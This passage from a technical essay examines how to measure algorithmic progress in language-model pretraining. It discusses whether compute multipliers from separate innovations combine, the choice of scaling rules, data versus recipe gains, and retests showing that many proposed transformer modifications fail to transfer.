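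| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap closed | Fewest steps after 24 hours | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 3,010 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 3,045 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3,125 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3,180 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 3,160 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 | 1.1 |

The runs differed greatly in length, so the final ranking partly reflects how long each model kept going. After one day, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 5 was only 35 steps behind it. Opus 5 stopped after three days, whereas Fable 5 had run 811 experiments by the end.

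The savings are modest. To reach the target, the baseline needs 1.21 times as many steps as Fable 5's recipe and 1.27 times as many as the human record. With the architecture and data fixed, months of human work and thousands of automated experiments have together improved on a tuned Muon baseline about as much as Muon's first version improved on AdamW in the main speedrun.

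## What happens when innovations are combined

Each speedrun record starts from the recipe behind the previous record, so the product of the separate speedups is exactly the total speedup. Most published multipliers come from separate experiments, and their product may not equal the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues found a product almost three times as large as the combined gain they measured, though the ratio falls to about 1.3 when both are calculated with the same method. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no gap. Any total that includes switching from the LSTM is far more uncertain than these gaps suggest, because the gain from that switch depends heavily on the compute budget.

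### Testing the product

If one innovation has a multiplier of 2 and another has a multiplier of 3, the usual assumption is that a recipe with both has a multiplier of 6. Each innovation then acts like extra compute in the scaling law:

L = E + A · (m₁ · m₂ · C)^(−α)

This holds only if m₁ is the same with and without the second innovation. Gundlach and colleagues point to Adam as an exception. It saves compute in transformers, yet most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or RMSProp, a simpler optimizer related to Adam.

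They tested the assumption by reverting parts of their modern transformer to older versions, first one at a time and then all together. For example, they changed the activation function, the nonlinear step in each feed-forward block, from SwiGLU back to GeLU. GeLU acts on each number in a vector separately, while SwiGLU uses one transformed copy of the vector to scale another.

| Change | Multiplier measured alone |
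|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Post-norm to pre-norm | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Sinusoidal encoding to RoPE | 1.44 |
| Inverse-square-root to cosine decay | below 1.05 |
| Product | 3.55 |
| All changes together | 1.33 |

Gundlach and colleagues count the two normalization changes as one innovation, for a total of four. They also compared the modern transformer with the LSTM. In that comparison, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

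The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence. Dividing the predicted 21.7 by 3.55 gives 6.1, which is roughly the measured advantage of the early-style transformer over the LSTM. The prediction is therefore the same 3.55 as before, multiplied by a gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured as a single step. Both products are too high by the same factor of about 2.7.

That factor also depends on how the gains are measured. The combined gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted scaling curves, while the separate multipliers come from individual training runs. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues also give combined gains from individual runs, which are 2.7 for the post-2017 changes and 5.9 for the modern transformer over the LSTM. It is therefore fairer to compare 3.55 with 2.7, which differ by a factor of only 1.3.

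Noise could produce a gap that small. All five separate multipliers use the modern transformer as their reference. If the transformer's run happened to reach the target with 7% less compute than usual, the product would rise by a factor of 1.07⁵ ≈ 1.40 but the combined gain by a factor of only 1.07, which would put them a factor of 1.3 apart. Ordinary variation between small runs can exceed 7% of compute.

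Sanderson and colleagues ran a similar test by adding three innovations to their plain nanoGPT model:

| | About 50M parameters | About 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.836 | 1.421 |
| RoPE | 1.870 | 1.350 |
| FlashAttention | 1.063 | 1.000 |
| Product | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The product of the individual multipliers is only 5% above the measured combined multiplier in the smaller model and 7% above it in the larger one. In the smaller model, the gap disappears without FlashAttention, whose multiplier of 1.063 is almost certainly noise. LayerNorm and RoPE alone multiply to 3.43, slightly less than the measured 3.48. In the larger model, the gap depends on the RoPE multiplier of 1.350, which comes from a set of results with at least one error. Neither model provides clear evidence that the innovations interact.

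### Removing parts and adding parts

Gundlach and colleagues explain their result with an analogy. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the modern car does not suit it. Someone who tested each old part this way would overestimate how much each new part had contributed. Reverting one component of a transformer to an older version could similarly hurt performance by creating a mismatch that would not exist if all the components were old.

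An invented example with two innovations, A and B, shows that the direction of the experiment matters. In both columns, the full recipe needs half as much compute as the plain one:

| | A and B depend on each other | A and B overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute with neither | 100 | 100 |
| Compute with only one | 90 | 60 |
| Compute with both | 50 | 50 |
| Multiplier when removing one | 90 / 50 = 1.80 | 60 / 50 = 1.20 |
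| Product of the removals | 3.24 | 1.44 |
| Multiplier when adding one | 100 / 90 = 1.11 | 100 / 60 = 1.67 |
| Product of the additions | 1.23 | 2.78 |
| True combined multiplier | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If innovations depend on each other, multiplying the savings measured by removing each one from the full combination overstates the total saving, and multiplying the savings measured by adding each one to the baseline understates it. If the innovations overlap, the errors reverse. With two innovations, the total is always the geometric mean of the two products, so measuring in both directions would remove the error.

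Gundlach and colleagues removed components and found that the product of the individual savings was higher than the combined saving, which suggests that the components depend on each other. Sanderson and colleagues added components, so the same result in their experiments would suggest that the components overlap. Both results count as sub-multiplicative, but they would have opposite causes.

Incomplete tuning could create some of the apparent dependence. Gundlach and colleagues searched for a new learning rate for every variant but did not retune settings such as batch size and initialization. If those settings suit the modern design best, reverting a component hurts performance partly because of them.

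When innovations interact, there is also no single correct way to divide the combined gain among them. In their historical totals, Gundlach and colleagues shrink the logarithm of each multiplier by the same proportion until the product matches the measured gain. With a combined gain of 1.33, RoPE's multiplier falls from 1.44 to 1.09 and pre-norm's from 1.87 to 1.15. If the combined gain were 2.7, RoPE's would fall only to 1.33 and pre-norm's to 1.63.

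### The total through 2023

For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM. It has three factors:

| Factor | Multiplier | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early-style transformer, with model sizes chosen by a 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Innovations treated as independent of scale | 2.6 | 12% |

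The rounded factors multiply to 3,390. The factor of 2.6 appears to be the product of 2 for mixture-of-experts, which is taken from the literature, and about 1.3 for the post-2017 changes.

The first two factors are linked. Gundlach and colleagues measured the early-style transformer with a good balance of size and data, which gave 1,309, and then calculated how much worse it would have done under the older rule. If the penalty for that rule were larger, the 352 would be smaller by the same factor and the total would not change. The total depends mainly on the extrapolated LSTM curve and on which network gets the 2023 budget.

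Ho and colleagues' rate of progress implies a 22,000-fold gain, 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' total. Better data and tokenizers could account for most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that these contribute factors of up to 3 and 1.68, but left them out of the total because the estimates were too uncertain. Including both at full value would raise the total to about 17,000.

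Ho's estimate is so imprecise that the two estimates do not seriously conflict. Over 9.6 years, Ho's estimate of one halving every eight months reduces compute requirements by a factor of 22,000, but the ends of its 95% interval give factors of about 270 and 50 million. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note by Whitfill, who argues that correcting for selection bias could lower Ho's estimate by about a factor of ten, which would put it below 3,360.

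The agreement also depends on choices in the analysis. An earlier version of the Gundlach paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The period from 2012 to 2023 is also closer to eleven years than to 9.6, and eleven years at Ho's central rate would give 93,000-fold, leaving a 28-fold gap.

The combined savings are far lower at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues multiply the 7.9-fold saving they measured by values from the literature of 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenizers, which gives 76-fold at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. For 10¹⁶ FLOP, they suggest that algorithms may have contributed only about a 20-fold gain. Hardware improved about 32-fold over a decade by Moore's law, so a researcher with a small budget may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

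### Balancing model size and data

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any additional compute into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that size and data should grow at similar rates, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after a model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the cost of the older rule by treating Hoffmann's fitted law as the truth:

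L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For the 2023 budget, the calculation is:

1. Kaplan's rule sets N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73, or about 50 billion parameters. By C = 6ND, that leaves 43 billion training tokens, less than one per parameter.
2. The two reducible terms are then 0.09 and 0.43, for a total of 0.53. Nearly all of the reducible loss comes from the shortage of data.
3. The best split of the same budget is 5.8 billion parameters and 373 billion tokens, with terms of 0.19 and 0.24 and a total of 0.43.
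4. With the best split, reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154). Reaching 0.53 therefore takes (0.43 / 0.53)^(1/0.154) ≈ 0.27 of the budget, using the unrounded losses.
5. The multiplier is 1 / 0.27 ≈ 3.7.

Repeating the calculation at other budgets shows that this correction is scale-dependent in an unusual way:

| Budget (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
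| 10²⁴ | 18 |

Kaplan's rule is nearly optimal for mid-range compute budgets, but it makes models too small at the lowest budgets and too large at the highest. Kaplan and colleagues worked largely in the middle range, where their mistake made almost no difference.

Developers may never have followed Kaplan's rule closely, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At that compute budget, following Kaplan's rule would have meant about 510 billion parameters, and training would have used 11 times as much compute as the best split between parameters and tokens needs to reach the same loss. By the same loss formula, GPT-3's actual split used about 3 times as much compute as needed.

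### The choice of reference

Innovations whose compute savings depend on scale can produce apparent progress without any new algorithms. This happens in Gundlach and colleagues' series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, one for each year, that differ only in compute.

The series improves every year when measured against an LSTM. On the fitted curves, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C, and the multiplier grows as C^0.39. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the multiplier grows about 73% a year with these rounded exponents. Gundlach and colleagues report 63%.

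The multiplier is 2 every year when the comparison is with a dense modern transformer, so measured progress is 0%. If the comparison is with a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule, the difference in how the models balance size and data would by itself raise the multiplier from 3.4 to 18 as the older model's budget grew from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP.

These rates are all correct, but they measure different things. A comparison with the LSTM measures how much a developer would lose today by returning to 2016 methods. Finding out whether researchers discovered anything useful last year requires a comparison with last year's recipe.

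### Comparing whole recipes

Comparing complete recipes is one way to avoid multiplying separate estimates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, with about nine billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, a set of useful text that a trained classifier picked from a far larger web scrape.

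One study trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because validation loss can't be compared fairly between datasets, the study scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better recipes had a compute multiplier of 3.7 and better data had a compute multiplier of 12.

The 3.7-fold gain already includes every interaction among the recipe's parts. Over six years it amounts to about 24% a year, compared with 51% a year for data. It excludes mixture-of-experts, because OLMo 2 is a dense model, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers, because the comparison starts from GPT-2.

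Data and recipes seem to combine more predictably than the components of a recipe do. A model that adds a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variance in benchmark scores. If scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, adding the effects on the score is equivalent to multiplying their compute multipliers. The combined multiplier would then be about 44. The remaining 12% of the variance could come from noise or from interactions between recipe and data.

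The data multiplier is probably less general than the recipe multiplier. A classifier that selects text for its effect on performance may favor text resembling the benchmarks. Patel and Han also expect careful selection to matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need so much text that strict filtering would force many repetitions. Gundlach and colleagues' limit of 3 for data comes from a study of budgets between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, where most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. However, that study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset.

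Patel and Han argue that model research mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, and they warn against concluding that it mattered little. As models, texts and clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out and training can become impossibly slow. Better normalization, initialization and attention kernels allow more growth before these problems occur. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't test this argument, because the old recipe still works at that scale. But the argument fits the evidence on normalization, where some baselines failed to train and had no finite multiplier.

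### Byrnes's tally

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similarly low figure by a different method. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, up to 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for everything they left out, which multiply to 9. Byrnes counts data, long-context methods and hardware-specific optimization separately, and admits to having no experience training language models.

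As a check, Byrnes looks at Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2's benchmark performance for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the roughly 600-fold saving might divide:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimization for the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes chose these numbers to fit the total, so the check shows only that the tally is possible. But Patel and Han's experiments, published seven months later, support the split. Their factors for algorithms and data multiply to 44, close to Byrnes's 40.

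A critic of the first version, in a comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than 40. The objection is strong if the gains multiply, because 40 innovations that each raised efficiency by 10% would together raise it about 45-fold. The Gundlach team pointed out in reply that many items on the critic's list, including Muon, came after the period their paper covers.

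The critic also noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model family, needed about a tenth as much compute as two 2023 families to reach the same score on a common-sense benchmark. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Since the families differ in both data and recipe, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Byrnes's low total also conflicts with industry estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that such figures partly count the same gain twice. Suppose a company doubles its chips, and utilization falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Engineers then restore it to 60%. Useful compute has doubled overall, but counting the added chips as a 2x gain in compute and the restored utilization as a 1.5x gain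 in algorithms would give 3x. Amodei may also be counting data improvements or unpublished methods, which outsiders can't check.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining loss measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. At the later rate, loss falls as much in six months as it would in about three and a half years at the earlier rate.

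The figures don't show how much of the gain came from algorithms. OpenAI plotted loss by date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, we can't separate the effects of more compute, better data and a better training recipe.

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that several causes coincided. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw says, and then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used the compute it had been unable to exploit. If so, the sudden drop reflects the timing of the release more than a burst of discoveries, and is also an example of research making larger scale usable.

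In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises doubts about the measurements. The held-out dataset is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. The tokenizer change came too early to explain the acceleration in 2026, but it could distort the slow trend before the acceleration.

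On December 4, Jared Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve, also plotted over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Calculating a combined multiplier would require either company to publish scaling curves for its old and new recipes on the same data. Dividing that multiplier among individual innovations would also require ablations.

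## Proposed improvements that do not transfer

Researchers have proposed far more changes to the transformer than developers have adopted. When other groups retest these proposals under the same conditions, many of the reported gains disappear, often because the original comparison was unfair to the baseline. Some retests have probably also missed improvements that work.

### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

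In the best-known retest, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google rebuilt 51 variants of the transformer in the code behind the company's T5 models. Their baseline had 223 million parameters and already used pre-norm and relative positions. With a few exceptions, each variant had about as many parameters or operations as the baseline. The team trained every model on 34 billion tokens of web text, almost always with the baseline's hyperparameters. They then fine-tuned the models for language understanding, summarization and question answering, and separately trained each design on translation.

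Fifteen of the 51 variants ended with a lower loss than the baseline, but only ten beat it by more than 0.015. That is three times the standard deviation of 0.005 that the team found between identical baseline runs, which it measured an eighth of the way through training. The ten were:

| Change | Final loss | Parameters (millions) | Operations (trillions) | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
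| Baseline | 1.838 | 223 | 11.1 | 3.50 |
| Five gated activations | 1.789–1.814 | 223 | 11.1 | 3.53–3.59 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 223 | 11.1 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 232 | 16.3 | 2.24 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1.785 | 648 | 11.7 | 3.20 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 1,100 | 11.7 | 3.18 |
| Product key memory | 1.798 | 421 | 386.6 | 0.25 |

The last four use more parameters, more operations or both, though an inefficient implementation inflated the operation count for product key memory. Only gated activations and RMSNorm clearly helped when parameters and operations were held equal. Both are now standard in open language models, and mixture-of-experts is common in the largest ones. The retest therefore predicted fairly well what developers would adopt, although it may also have influenced them.

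### SwiGLU

SwiGLU had the lowest loss of the gated activations. An ordinary feed-forward block computes

ReLU(xW₁)W₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. SwiGLU scales one transformed copy of the input by another:

(Swish(xW) ⊙ xV)W₂

Here Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a smoother version of ReLU. Because the matrix V adds parameters, the inner vector must be a third shorter to keep the total the same. Multiplying the two copies seems to matter more than the choice of nonlinear function, since a version without a nonlinear function still reached a loss of 1.798.

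Gundlach and colleagues measured a multiplier of 1.17 for SwiGLU over GeLU. On their fitted curve, that corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.05, which is no larger than the variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between identical small runs. Narang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They ran each variant five times for an eighth of the full training length, and the average loss was 2.127 for SwiGLU and 2.179 for GeLU. The gap of 0.052 is more than ten times the standard deviation of either variant's loss.

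A rough interpolation between the baseline's early and final losses suggests that the baseline would need 1.3 to 1.4 times as many steps to match SwiGLU. This probably overstates the compute multiplier, because the models trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, and extra steps help little by that point.

### Explanations for the failures

Narang and colleagues considered five explanations. They doubted that their code was too unusual, since one of the transformer's inventors had created it and it had produced leading results. They thought their tasks covered most common uses. To check for implementation mistakes, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new version was correct. They also argued that a useful improvement shouldn't need careful tuning. They favored the remaining explanation, that most modifications don't transfer to new code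 and new tasks.

The argument about tuning is the weakest. The team tested it on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, by trying 25 other configurations. Only two beat the first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, closing 62% of the gap to the baseline's 2.182. But it cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarged the model, which removed much of the original idea.

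Several of the successful changes, including mixture-of-experts, the Switch Transformer and two variants of Synthesizer, came from the same codebase. Methods may work best in the software where their inventors developed them. Favoritism is less likely. Co-author Noam Shazeer had proposed several of the gated activations, but co-author Zhenzhong Lan had worked on ALBERT, whose sharing of parameters between layers was among the worst performers.

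### Weak baselines and unequal tuning

The problem is older than the transformer. In 2017, several new recurrent networks appeared to have overtaken the LSTM. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave an automatic tuner control of the learning rate and the other main hyperparameters for three designs. One was the recurrent highway network, and another was a network whose structure came from an automated search (NAS). The table gives perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, for models with about 24 to 28 million parameters:

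| Design | Best earlier result | Result after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Every design improved, but the LSTM improved most, moving from last place to first. This is probably because researchers had tuned the newer designs more thoroughly while developing them. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity et al., 2017) independently reports a perplexity of 57.3 with a plain LSTM.

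Reusing settings tuned for another dataset can hurt results as much as not tuning at all. With settings tuned for Penn Treebank, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2, a dataset about twice the size. Tuning it on WikiText-2 lowered that to 65.9, where lower is better. This gap is far larger than most differences between architectures. Later comparisons similarly made new optimizers look better than they were by running AdamW with its default settings.

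A baseline can also be weak because researchers measure it before its learning rate has finished decaying. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in several papers that claimed faster training. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new method and its baseline both train for 100,000 steps, but the new method takes 80 hours and the baseline takes 100. Comparing the two at hour 80 would be unfair to the baseline. If its learning rate decays linearly to zero, the rate is still 20% of its peak at that point, so the baseline hasn't yet had the benefit of the final decay. A fair test would use a shorter baseline run, with the decay scheduled to finish at hour 80.

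Kaddour and colleagues retested six methods under fixed budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on one GPU, and fully decayed the learning rate in every run. To make times comparable between machines, they multiplied the number of steps by the time per step on a reference machine. The six methods were the optimizers Lion and Sophia, two ways of skipping uninformative training examples, and two ways of reducing the computation done in layers. One of the last two, layer stacking, trains a shallow model, copies its layers to double the depth, and continues training.

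Layer stacking did best, but its advantage disappeared as the training budget grew. When a T5 model was tested on following instructions, layer stacking beat the baseline by 4.7 points with a 6-hour budget and by 0.9 with 12 hours, but scored 0.6 points lower with 24 hours. None of the six methods clearly improved performance on the test tasks at 24 hours. Selecting examples didn't help even when Kaddour and colleagues ignored the time the selection took. These runs were tiny by current standards, so they are better evidence about the original comparisons than about large models.

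### A real gain of 1% and a false gain of 9%

Even well-tuned runs vary, because each starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order. Suppose an innovation really does save 1% of compute. At a loss of 2.18, with a scaling exponent of 0.05 and no constant term, it lowers the loss by

2.18 × (1 − 1.01^(−0.05)) ≈ 0.0011

The baseline runs that Narang and colleagues repeated had a standard deviation of 0.005 at about that loss. The rest follows:

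1. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √2 ≈ 0.0071, more than six times the gain.
2. The better method therefore loses about 44% of single comparisons.
3. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 16 × (0.005 / 0.0011)² ≈ 330 runs of each version.
4. A saving of 10% lowers the loss by about 0.010 and needs only about four runs of each.

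Forty innovations that each improve efficiency by 1% would together improve it by almost half if their gains multiplied, but few researchers could repeat training runs enough times to confirm even one of them. The nanoGPT speedrun can accept such small gains because its runs are short enough to repeat many times.

Noise can also make a worthless change look like an improvement. If a researcher tries 20 worthless changes, one run each, the best will on average look about 1.9 standard deviations better than an accurately measured baseline. That is a loss difference of 0.0093, or an apparent compute saving of about 9%. Rerunning the winner with new random seeds would expose most such errors. When Melis and colleagues reran their best models, the original scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. They concluded that perplexity differences were reliable only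 if they were about 1.0 or more.

A method chosen from many candidates may also work well only on the dataset used to choose it. The NAS design was selected from thousands of candidates tested on Penn Treebank. It nearly matched the tuned LSTM on that dataset but did worse on WikiText-2, with a perplexity of 69.8 against the LSTM's 65.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that the design may have been overfitted to Penn Treebank.

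### Rankings that change with size

The result of a fair comparison at one model size may not hold at another, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the validation loss for four of the architectures. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search, the gated version uses a relative of SwiGLU, and Performer approximates attention so that the compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text.

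| Size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer | Gated version | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 2.16 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.49 | – |

A researcher who tested only the tiny models would have preferred the Evolved Transformer to the standard one. At the large size, the Evolved Transformer used 44% more operations than the standard transformer and still had a slightly higher loss. Performer improved by 3% between the base and large sizes, while the standard transformer improved by 8%.

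The gated version led by 0.12 at the smallest size, but that lead had disappeared at the largest. Part of it came from extra parameters, since the smallest gated model had 26 million and the standard one 16 million. Tay and colleagues also used one training setup throughout, so some designs may have scaled badly because the settings suited them less as they grew. They warn that they scaled up their largest Switch Transformer poorly.

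Loss did not fully predict performance on language tasks. The largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had the same loss as the large standard transformer, 1.61. But on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 68.0, while the standard transformer scored 78.3.

### A retest from 2026

Most of these studies predate current models. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, applied the same approach to newer proposals. The team trained a Llama-style baseline and 19 modifications with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, then repeated part of the experiment with 3 billion. Every run used the same hyperparameters. The score is the average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, and three baseline runs at the smaller size had a standard deviation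 of 0.21 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Modification | Change at 1.2B (points) | Change at 3B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | +0.7 | diverged |
| Query-key normalization | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| ReLU² instead of SwiGLU | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Query-key normalization and GeGLU | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Hyper-connections | −2.0 | diverged |
| Attention Residuals | −6.1 | −6.7 |
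| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 | −18.0 |

At the smaller size, six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. Nineteen tests at the 5% level have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive, so Zhao and colleagues applied a stricter threshold, which only Softpick and HybridNorm passed.

Softpick gives no attention weight to tokens that would otherwise get less than an equal share. HybridNorm uses pre-norm in the attention blocks and post-norm in the feed-forward blocks. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three random seeds. This fits older evidence that post-norm becomes harder to train as networks get deeper.

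Even the Softpick result is less certain than it appears, because the threshold treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. Zhao and colleagues also compared three Softpick runs with three baseline runs, using a test that allows for this uncertainty, and got a p-value of 0.005. Multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of tests gives 0.10, which is no longer significant.

The results for the larger models seem to contradict the paper's title, but they all rely on one baseline run, which may have been weak. All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. If noise was similar at both sizes, even the smallest of those leads was more than four standard deviations. However, moving to the larger size raised the baseline's score by only 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 to 3.0 points for six of the seven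 modifications.

A low learning rate could explain a weak baseline. Zhao and colleagues used a peak of 0.0003 at both sizes. *Physics of Language Models*, a study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, searched widely and settled on 0.002 to 0.003 for a similar model with 1.3 billion parameters. That study used batches four times as large, which usually need a higher rate, but probably not one seven to ten times higher.

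The two worst attention results also show why a small difference in loss can be misleading. Sigmoid attention had a validation loss 2.4% above the baseline's, and its benchmark score fell by 16 points. Scalable-Softmax, another replacement for the usual attention weights, had a loss 3.0% above the baseline's, and its score fell by 6 points. Zhao and colleagues say that a ranking by loss would place both near the baseline. But with a scaling exponent of 0.05, these losses imply that the baseline could match sigmoid attention's loss with about 62% of the compute and Scalable-Softmax's with about 55%.

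### When the retest is at fault

Hyper-connections and Attention Residuals did badly in this retest, but Qin and colleagues found clear gains from Attention Residuals and from a constrained form of hyper-connections, and very large models now use both. The code may explain much of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a partial version of hyper-connections because their codebase did not allow the full one. They also used one variant of Attention Residuals, and its loss was 13% above the baseline's. Since Attention Residuals work elsewhere, a failure that large suggests a problem with the variant or its settings. The retest's smaller models could also have contributed.

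Results from a single codebase can mislead in either direction, because a method may look good only in its inventors' software or look bad because another team's software can't accommodate it. Fixed hyperparameters can also bias a comparison. Narang's and Zhao's teams fixed them to keep the comparison clean, but this favors the baseline if the settings suit it best.

### Canon layers and an experiment that was too small

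Canon layers are a clearer example of a retest that missed a gain. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector h a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Canon layers have learned weights, and placing them at four points in each transformer layer adds at most 0.15% to the parameter count. In an earlier test on models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the gain was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. Allen-Zhu, who helped develop Canon layers, argues that this test was too weak to detect a real gain.

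The new study has 64 training runs, 16 of them on transformers. Those 16 runs form eight matched pairs, using models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on one or two trillion tokens. Both runs in a pair use the same data, data order, random seed and learning rate, and each setting uses the two best learning rates from a wider search. The Canon version also applies RoPE to only a quarter of each attention head, so the results show the combined effect of both changes.

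Canon won all eight pairs on an average of 13 benchmarks. If it made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, or somewhat higher because the pairs are not fully independent. In every setting, even the worst Canon run beat the best ordinary run. The saving below is the reduction in tokens needed to match the ordinary model's final accuracy on the MMLU exam:

| Parameters and tokens | MMLU without Canon | MMLU with Canon | Tokens saved | Implied multiplier |
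|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, 1 trillion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 1.3B, 2 trillion | 45.5 | 46.8 | 37% | 1.59 |
| 3B, 1 trillion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% | 1.47 |
| 8B, 1 trillion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% | 1.39 |

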